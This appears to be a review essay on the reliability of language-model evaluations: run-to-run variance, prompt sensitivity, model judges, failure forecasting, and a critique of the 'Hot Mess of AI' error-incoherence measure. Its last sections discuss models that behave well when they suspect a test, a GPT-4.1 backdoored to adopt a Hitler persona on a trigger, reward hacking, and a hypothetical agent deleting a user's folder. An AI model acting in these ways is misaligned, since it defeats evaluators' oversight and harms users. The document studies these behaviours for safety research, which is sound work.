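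Honarvar and colleagues tested models on programming problems in which only the values changed. One of their templates asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions, and the positions vary. They call the set of all versions of a template a question neighbourhood. Each of the 60 templates had 100 versions, and 22 models answered every version five times at each of two temperatures, for 1.32 million responses.

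A program checked each solution with a fixed set of tests, then compared its output with a correct solution's on random inputs. For each neighbourhood, the team calculated accuracy and two scores, correctness potential and consistent correctness, which correspond to pass@5 and pass^5. A large difference between the two scores means that the model solves many versions on some attempts but not on others. If the difference is small and accuracy is below 100%, the model mostly fails the same versions every time.

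All 22 models solved some neighbourhoods completely, others not at all, and a significant portion only in part. Setting the temperature to 0 made some models more consistent and had little effect on accuracy. The models date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the method matters more now than the results.

Honarvar and colleagues find it implausible that a model capable of real reasoning could solve such a problem for many pairs of positions but not for 100 and 200. This argument is strong when the values are arbitrary, but weaker for some of the cases the team included on purpose. One of these asks for all the elements between positions 0 and 1, excluding both, so the right answer is an empty list. A person might get this wrong too. Since a partly solved neighbourhood can contain a few versions that are harder than the rest, an evaluator should look at which values fail before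 calling the failures arbitrary.

### Hallucination as instability

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define hallucination as instability under rephrasing, whereas most people use the word for any confident falsehood. Under their definition, a model that gives the same false answer to every paraphrase of a question is wrong but does not hallucinate.

In one study, researchers had models answer ten paraphrases of each question with greedy decoding. They scored each model by the majority agreement among the ten answers, averaged over all questions. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 23.8%. After the researchers removed 32% of its parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model, it scored 55.9%. They conclude that compression can make a model more reliable by removing redundant internal pathways.

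The evidence for this is thin. On two sets of 50 questions, the compressed model's score rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% in arithmetic and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. The researchers work for a company that is seeking a patent on the compression method. They also attribute the arithmetic gain to the original model's inconsistent answer formats, so at least part of what they measured was a difference in how answers were presented.

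A model's answers can become more stable without becoming more correct. When asked for the largest planet in ten paraphrases, the original model gave a mixture of answers that included Jupiter. The compressed model answered "the sun" to six of the ten, which raised the stability score from 20% to 60%.

### Is prompt sensitivity a grading artefact?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only the format of a prompt could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most variation of this kind comes from rigid grading rather than from the models.

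Some grading methods count the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without checking any text it generates. Others look for an exact string and mark a correct answer wrong if it is phrased differently. A new prompt format can therefore change the score even if the model's ability to answer is the same.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid rule-based grading, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, however, a rule-based program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave results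 about as steady as the model judge's.

This is convincing evidence that grading caused most of the swings in accuracy, but not that the models' decisions were stable. Human annotators labelled the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues read the results as a sign that templates hardly matter, but the label changed at least once for 27% of the questions overall and for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

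As with seeds, the score can stay steady across templates while individual answers change. The annotators' labels for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance, and for yes-or-no labels it is essentially the ICC, with templates in place of reruns. At an accuracy of 90%, it implies that two templates give different outcomes on about 4% of the questions. If those differences were random and the test used all 1,172 questions in the ARC-Challenge test set, accuracy would vary between templates with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues measured. So the templates may have been about equally good on average, each with a slightly different set of errors. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests the same explanation for judges, whose individual verdicts can diverge while the overall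 correlations look similar.

The effect also depends on the kind of change. Romanou and colleagues measured how much the worst change of each kind lowered accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point or less for Claude Opus 4.5 and most of the open-weight models, which agrees with the results from Hua's team. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on paraphrases, but it ran with minimal reasoning. Changes such as typos and split words lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points for every model. Because each figure is for the worst of several changes, chance makes it somewhat too large. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that text from a language model may be easier for other models to process than what people type.

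Replacing a rigid grader with a model judge also raises the question of how stable the judge is. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote *JudgeSense* partly as a reply to Hua's team. They tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared agreement across two wordings with agreement across two runs of one wording. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement by these amounts:

| Task for the judge | Loss of agreement, in points |
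|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Pick the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

Only the first two losses were clearly above the researchers' threshold of 2 points once they allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer. A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to disagree with itself, but coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced the scale to two values. Hua's judges had the simpler job of only comparing an answer with the correct one, and switching from a Google judge to an OpenAI judge barely changed the results. Model judges therefore look fairly safe for questions with a known answer, but much less safe for rating quality.

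Rewording an instruction is most likely to change a model's judgment in borderline cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran two equivalent instructions 20 times each on ten questions. One judge preferred the same response under both instructions on eight questions, and the other did so on seven. Inconsistency grew mainly on questions that were already borderline.

A judge can lose little agreement from rewording and still be unstable if its agreement on reruns is already low. In the coherence task, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself 91.6% of the time on reruns and 73.6% across wordings, a loss of 18 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude judges with less than 90% agreement on reruns from their pooled figures.

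## How well a single decision can be predicted

Even a forecaster who knew every input's failure probability, p, could not predict which of model B's responses would fail, because the responses depend on random draws the software has not yet made.

### The best possible forecast

Suppose a forecaster states a probability f that the next response will fail. Count a failure as Y = 1 and a success as Y = 0. The Brier score is the average of (f − Y)², so 0 is perfect and lower is better. A response fails with probability p, which gives an error of (1 − f)², and succeeds with probability 1 − p, which gives an error of f². The expected score is therefore:

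p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when f = p. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses the same identity to train agents, because an agent whose reward depends on the Brier score does best by stating its true chance of success. No forecast made before the response can have an expected Brier score below the within-input variance, which is the average of p(1 − p) over all inputs.

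Good forecasts have two properties, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the results, so about 30% of the responses given a 30% chance of failure do fail. They discriminate if failures get higher forecasts than successes. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated for models A, B and C, but has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

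These are the best scores that a forecaster who knows every p can expect:

| Model | Best accuracy | Lowest Brier score | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

To measure accuracy, the forecaster predicts whichever outcome is more likely, failure or success. For C, that prediction is right on all 80 stable inputs and on half of the 20 unstable ones. To measure AUROC, each failure is paired with each success. 100 responses from C contain on average 20 failures and 80 successes, which make 1,600 pairs. The forecaster ranks 1,500 of them correctly. In the other 100, both responses come from unstable inputs and the forecasts tie, which counts as half correct, so the AUROC is (1,500 + 50) / 1,600 = 0.97.

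Accuracy is misleading here because always forecasting "no failure" is right 80% of the time for all three models but catches no failures. A high AUROC can also mislead. The AUROC for C is close to 1, even though half of C's failures come from inputs on which the forecaster can only guess.

A useful baseline for the Brier score is a constant forecast of 20%, which scores 0.16 for every model. Knowing p removes all of that error for A, none for B and 69% for C. These shares are the models' ICCs, so an evaluator who has measured the ICC knows the largest share of the baseline score that any forecast made before the response could remove.

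### What more data can cure

A real forecaster falls short of a perfect score because of chance in the model, which adds the p(1 − p) term, and because the forecaster doesn't know p exactly, which adds the (f − p)² term. More data can reduce only the second term.

Suppose the forecaster has already run each input K times and uses the share of failures as the forecast. The expected Brier score is then the within-input variance multiplied by 1 + 1/K:

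| Earlier runs per input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.053 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.160 | 0.050 |

For B, these forecasts are worse than saying 20% every time, because all the differences between the inputs' records are noise. The remedy is to pull each record towards the overall failure rate μ:

f = μ + w(p̂ − μ), where w = between / (between + within / K)

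For B, w is 0 and the forecast is always 20%. For C with one earlier run, w is 0.69, and the expected score improves from 0.100 to 0.084.

For some inputs, the outcome of a single run remains uncertain no matter how many times the model has been run on them. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) studied two small models on mathematics problems and selected 148 starting points from which a model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts. After four more attempts from each, 55 starting points had at most two successes in eight, 55 had three to five, and 38 had at least six. Eight attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. But the four new attempts alone gave mixed results for 58% of the starting points, so selecting for mixed results does not fully explain the pattern.

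### Forecasts from earlier runs

When a model's other attempts at a task are on record, they predict the outcome of a single attempt well. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with results from LiveClawBench, in which 17 models attempted 134 tasks about three times each. Forecasting every run from the same model's other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103.

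About 70% of the variance in these results lay between model–task pairs, and the other 30% lay within them. With a failure rate of 58%, the total variance is 0.24, so even a forecaster who knew every pair's true failure probability would score about 0.07. Chance therefore accounts for most of the forecasts' score of 0.103, even though they were based on only about two earlier runs.

The researchers did a similar analysis of τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents with four runs per task. When they forecast each run from the task's other three, the median AUROC was 0.855. To estimate the ceiling, they also included the run being forecast, which raised the median to 0.954. That estimate is too high because each outcome helps to predict itself. With four runs, the same calculation would give model B an AUROC of about 0.83, although its true ceiling is 0.5. The agents' true ceiling probably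 lies between the two medians.

Other models' results can also help predict whether a model will fail a problem. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed runs of seven recent models on SWE-Bench Verified and scored each problem by the share of 16 other models that failed it. This score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, although it contains no information about the model being tested.

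Their analysis of repeated runs suggests why this works. For two older Llama models on 522 software problems, the difficulty of the problem accounted for 53% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same problem accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from a particular model being unusually good or bad at a particular problem. Newer models may differ, but a forecaster who knows how hard a problem is for other models may already have most of the information available before the run.

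### Forecasts from the request alone

A new request has no record, so the forecaster has to rely on its visible features. On two collections of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.62 from the problem text and the name of the software project. On LiveClawBench, the topic and the benchmark designers' difficulty rating gave 0.83. They also cite earlier work that reached 0.84 on SWE-Bench Verified with task features and 0.79 with the problem statement alone.

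Pooling results from several agents can inflate a forecaster's score. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a forecaster can rank many pairs of runs correctly by knowing only which agent is running. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a forecast that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715. The effect is smaller on LiveClawBench, where the model's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.57.

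Somebody with access to a model's internal state can do better than with the text. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a model's activations after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of forecasts from the question's length and from its words:

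| Model and task | Success rate | Length | Words | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics, greedy decoding | 72% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 87% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 92% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B became more accurate, but its failures became harder for the probe to predict. The failures may not have become more random, though, because a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the high reasoning setting.

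Only the first row concerns a single answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicted whether the most common of five answers was right, and for the programming model, whether any of five attempts passed. These outcomes depend less on chance than a single sampled response does, which can raise the highest score a probe could achieve. Greedy decoding should also reduce the role of chance, and Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that this makes its results easier to predict, but their evidence is mixed. Compared with the majority of five answers, greedy results were easier to predict for one model (0.84 against 0.76), about as easy for another, and much harder for a third (0.68 against 0.85).

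### Assessor models

An assessor is a model that predicts another model's scores. According to *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), a perfect assessor's only remaining error would come from the randomness of the model it assesses.

Real assessors have been far from perfect. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained 12 assessors for each model by combining four ways of turning the question text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Prediction was even harder on a different benchmark.

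They also measured how many questions an assessor could let through while keeping the error rate among them below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs did well, partly because the strongest model was already right 75% of the time. The share let through fell sharply at a 10% limit and was near zero for limits below 5%.

The language models in PredictaBoard date from 2024 or earlier, and the assessors saw only the question. The assessors' poor results don't show that the failures were random, since a better assessor might find patterns these missed. People may not do much better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's predictions of GPT-4's performance were only marginally better than chance.

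### The model's own confidence

Asking a model to estimate its chance of success takes little compute and no training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models for this estimate before each of 1,140 Python tasks. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

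Rabanser and colleagues included this kind of self-assessment in their broader study of agent reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Their twelve measures fall into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
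|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | Outcomes varied for every model; agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and formats, but many did worse on reworded instructions |
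| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

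Calibrated confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check unless it also tends to be higher for successes than for failures. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at separating their successes from their failures.

The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low base. For most models, accepting only the highest-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than choosing answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers excluded 24 of the original 50 tasks for containing errors, which left 26. If an agent fails about 5 of those, an AUROC of around 0.7 from one run has a standard error of roughly 0.14.

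Rabanser and colleagues' "predictability" is narrower than an observer's ability to forecast failures. They asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished the task, when it could review everything it had done. An observer could predict model A perfectly by listing the 20 inputs it fails on, even if A reported 95% confidence on all of them. The researchers argue that asking the agent is the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces. But an operator who can label outcomes can keep a record of earlier runs without access to the model's internals.

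Training can make stated confidence more informative. Hathidara trained a small Qwen agent in three simulated environments, and the AUROC of its confidence on recorded runs rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well in two of the three environments. In a further experiment, a live agent learned mainly to identify which tasks it would fail. Telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task remained harder.

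*GraphACM* (2026) predicts success from how similar an agent's actions are across repeated runs. With three recent models, this method had an average AUROC of 0.811, against 0.769 for stated confidence. Both methods predicted whether at least half of ten runs succeeded, so these figures don't show how well either predicts a single run.

### Watching the run

The ceiling set by p applies to forecasts made before the model responds. An observer who has seen some of the model's random choices could in principle predict the outcome better. For example, if a coding agent has just edited the wrong file, the run's chance of failing may be higher than p.

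To test this, researchers have to compare successful and failed runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent solved one Django task in nine attempts out of ten and another in only one. Using each task's failure rate as the forecast gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task. In their large collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind an ordinary AUROC compare different tasks or different models. These are some of the results when researchers separate the two comparisons:

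| Forecast | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, Llama 3 coding agents | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| First 5 turns of the run, same agents | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 20 turns of the run, same agents | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| First 20 turns or fewer, Qwen3-Coder agent | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Gap between the top two logits, reasoning models | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The last row comes from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026). The other rows come from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who estimate that an early monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to make stopping unpromising runs worthwhile. Shi and Assunção found that adding a monitor's score to what they already knew about the problem and the model changed the AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero, with an equivalence margin of 0.02.

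*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more positive result. Its confidence estimate, which draws on a store of past attempts, still ranked attempts much better than chance among questions of equal difficulty. But difficulty here meant how many of three other models solved the question, so it had only four levels. Two questions at the same level can have quite different values of p for the model under test, and the ranking may reflect that difference.

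### Predicting which inputs are unstable

An operator may be able to predict that an input is unstable but not what its outcome will be. For model C, a forecaster who knows p can name all 20 unstable inputs but will still be wrong on about half of their outcomes. The operator can then send those inputs to a person or to another model. This doesn't help with model B, because its inputs are all equally unstable.

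Some evidence suggests that instability follows patterns. Larsen's classifier used features of the prompt to separate unstable prompts from stable ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. To test whether different models are unstable on the same inputs, Alam (2026, *What the Window Does Not Contain*) asked 12 models questions about excerpts from venture-financing documents, repeating each question 20 times at temperature 0.7. The ten larger models were 94% to 97% accurate, and each changed its answer at least once on 6 to 29 of about 427 questions.

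For every ordered pair of these ten models, Alam took the five least stable questions for one model and counted how many were among the other's ten least stable. Of 450 possible matches, 84 occurred, against 9.4 expected by chance, a ratio of 8.9. Among questions of similar difficulty, the overlap was still 5.6 times what chance would produce, so a shared set of hard questions does not fully explain it.

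Instability in one model is therefore a useful warning of instability in another, although it misses most cases. More than 80% of the possible matches did not occur, and 39 of the 90 pairs had none. Some of the overlap may also come from the servers. The three models that Alam accessed directly through their developers overlapped more with each other (57%) than the seven accessed through a shared routing service did (15%), although three models are too few to be sure. The benchmark also contains few questions that could reveal instability, because the model was right between 30% and 70% of the time in only 1.9% of the combinations of model and question.

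Answers were less stable when the excerpt did not state the answer, changing in 26.4% of cases across all 12 models, compared with 8.5% when it did. Alam then recut the excerpts for ten questions to include the missing evidence. The share of unstable cases fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, but the interval for the change ran from a fall of 16.5 points to a rise of 4.9. The missing evidence may therefore not cause the instability, even though it helps predict where it will occur.

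## What a high share of random error does and does not show

Evaluators may want to use the random share of a model's error to infer why the model fails. A model that makes the same mistake every time could be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, while one that fails differently on each run seems merely unreliable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to forecast how more capable AI systems will fail. The paper came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Critics have challenged both its measure of random error and its forecast.

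### Variance as a share of error

The researchers split a model's error on a question into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The totals cover all the questions in a set. A score of 0 means the model makes exactly the same errors on every run, and a score near 1 means almost none of its error is consistent.

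In the running example, the right outcome is always no failure, which counts as 0. On an input with failure probability p, the average outcome is p, so the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so over a whole test set, error-incoherence is the within-input variance divided by the failure rate.

The ICC divides by the total variance instead, and the two measures are related as follows:

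error-incoherence = (1 − failure rate) × (1 − ICC)

If the ICC stays the same and the model fails less often, error-incoherence rises. The last two rows of this table show how misleading that can be:

| Model | Failure rate | Two runs disagree | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 32% | 0.80 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0.25 |
| C after a repair | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Fails on every input with probability 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 0.99 |

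Error-incoherence can rise while a model gets safer. In the fourth row, a developer has fixed the ten inputs on which C always failed. The failure rate halves and no input gets worse, but error-incoherence doubles. The model in the last row has higher error-incoherence than B, although it fails only a twentieth as often.

Hägele and colleagues chose a relative measure to compare models with different error rates, and they point out that a model can have less error but higher error-incoherence. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", which most readers would take to mean confused or erratic behaviour in general. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

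### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, 5,700 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 responses to each question.

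Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer on average or took more actions. This held across all the tasks and frontier models. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared responses to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same.

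The results for model size were mixed. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, but the researchers describe the rise as noisy. They found a similar rise in Google's Gemma 3 family but not in Meta's Llama 3.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small models with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as models learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

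But "variance" means something different in this experiment. The models used greedy decoding, so the variance must come from the 4,096 different starting points, not from reruns. If a model always drifted off course from certain starting points, its errors would be perfectly repeatable and would still count as variance.

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it.

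### Why more accurate models can score higher

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the link between accuracy and error-incoherence is even stronger in the version of the measure used for the size results, which uses a logarithmic error instead of a squared one. Each response is a single letter, which in effect gives that letter a probability of 1 and the others 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the software replaces each 0 with a tiny number, and every wrong answer then adds about 27.6 to the error.

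The software also averages the responses in a way that puts almost all the weight on the most common answer. If g is the share of responses that are right and m is the share that give the most common answer, then approximately:

bias² = 27.6 × (m − g)

variance = 27.6 × (1 − m)

When the most common answer is right, m equals g and the bias is zero, so all the error counts as variance, even if the model is rarely wrong. Under this version, B scores about 1 and C about 0.5.

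Graham and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented results. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, and a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Yet the two models are equally consistent, because two runs of either model would disagree about 20% of the time.

In a reanalysis of the original data, error-incoherence on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. But four other measures, including how often two responses disagree, fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. The same was true on GPQA.

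This is strong evidence that the larger models in these families change their answers less often. Among the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, by contrast, larger models were often no more consistent. The original result can still be right, because a model can change its answers less often while a larger share of its remaining errors is random. Greater accuracy alone would also lower most of the alternative measures, since a model that is nearly always right can't disagree with itself very often.

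Greater accuracy doesn't always raise error-incoherence. On the easy questions, larger models were more accurate and had lower error-incoherence, perhaps because they made their few remaining errors every time.

### Do random errors rule out a wrong goal?

The blog post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the share of a model's error that is random reveals little about whether the model will pursue goals of its own. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but the post questions whether this is any reason to believe the model won't work against people's interests.

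Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He argued that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards a harmful goal.

The reply describes the typical error of such a model well, but a ratio can't rule out a rare, consistent failure. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of ordinary requests and always fails on the 1 in 1,000 requests that contain a certain phrase. Its error-incoherence is 0.90, even though its failure on the phrase is completely systematic. The ratio also gives every failure the same weight, so a wrong date counts as much as a deleted database.

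The post also objects that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which would hide a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That would be true if the model acted on its goal during the test. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would make only ordinary mistakes in one, and those could be as random as any other model's.

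According to the post, bias can also come from a lack of ability. The smallest models in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the algorithm, and a broken model that always gives the same answer has no random error. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this description of the broken model but said he was confused by the distinction between lacking an ability and lacking a propensity. The distinction matters for inferring intent because a consistent error is evidence of a wrong goal only if the model could have avoided it.

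The post argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stays the same or falls as models grow. For example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3. Sohl-Dickstein responded that two of the paper's three main settings show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. One is the bowl experiment. The other is a survey of opinions, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and institutions by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The evidence from language models is mixed, as the paper's abstract acknowledges.

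The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy passages in the team's blog post but defended the paper. The revised blog post fairly describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

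### Long reasoning or hard questions?

Comparing different questions can't separate the effect of long reasoning from that of difficulty. A hard question may lead a model both to reason longer and to give varying answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also compared long and short responses to the same question.

That comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it leaves other explanations open. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a longer one can make a plausible case for any of them. Longer responses would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever model answers it. The model might also reason for longer on runs where it is already unsure, in which case the uncertainty would cause the extra length.

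The best way to test whether longer reasoning causes more random errors is to change its length deliberately. When the team gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper therefore supports a correlation between reasoning length and random error, but not the claim that longer reasoning makes errors more random.

The correlation between longer runs and higher error-incoherence looks solid. Differences in accuracy can't explain it on the software problems, where the team used squared error and scored each unit test separately. Longer runs failed more of those tests, which on its own would have lowered error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. The team stopped each attempt after 250 messages or an hour and counted the problem as unsolved, which may have added some variation, as it may have on GAIA.

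### Different failures behind one number

Error-incoherence also combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder the user wanted to keep. It might have read the instruction to keep the folder but lost track of it thousands of tokens later. It might never have checked what was in the folder. Or it might have considered the instruction but given it too little weight.

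A developer can test these explanations by rerunning the task with small changes. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion should prevent the first kind of failure, and prompting the agent to look inside the folder should prevent the second. If the agent still deletes the folder after both changes, the third explanation becomes more likely.

This objection holds, because any of the three failures could happen on every run or only on some. Hägele and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they write that they did not explore the mechanisms behind the trends. We don't yet know which kind of failure accounts for most of the random error they measured. An agent losing track of its instructions and small errors accumulating over many steps would both fit the rise with length.

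### From variance to intent

Failures that look random can depend systematically on something the evaluator didn't record. For example, a model might fail whenever the date in its standing instructions falls on a weekend. An evaluator who spread the reruns evenly over a week, without treating the date as part of the input, would see every input fail two times in seven. The results would look like model B's, with an ICC of 0 and an error-incoherence of 0.71. If the evaluator fixed the date, every outcome would repeat.

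Something similar may have affected the multiple-choice results in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The 30 responses to each question came from ten prompts with different worked examples, with three responses per prompt. If a model reliably changed its answer because of particular examples, the researchers would have counted that as variance.

Developers can train such a dependence into a model on purpose. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which a trigger is paired with answers in the persona of Adolf Hitler and most of the other examples are ordinary. An evaluator whose test set lacked the trigger could easily miss the persona and find only the model's everyday mistakes.

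An evaluator who suspects that a feature affects a model's answers can vary that feature and measure how much of the variation in answers it explains. Graham and colleagues asked models 20 factual questions, each in a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant cue, such as a threat or an offer of a tip. For the models whose answers varied noticeably, the variation within one version was several times larger than the extra variation between versions. The cues therefore explained little of the inconsistency, but other features could still explain more.

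Answers can also vary because a model has no preference. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and each model picked a given country only some of the time. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so its earlier choices may have reflected indifference more than confused values.

High variance can still count against some claims about intent. Researchers often study misaligned behaviour in models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and they usually report how often these models give a misaligned response. That rate doesn't show whether a model has one stable persona or switches between several. Graham and colleagues asked 175 questions 20 times each, choosing questions that were clear and either had high stakes or an obvious answer, and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the responses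 into incompatible positions. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave about 2.4, and when asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. It would be hard to attribute a single stable goal to that model, even if its rate of misaligned responses were steady.

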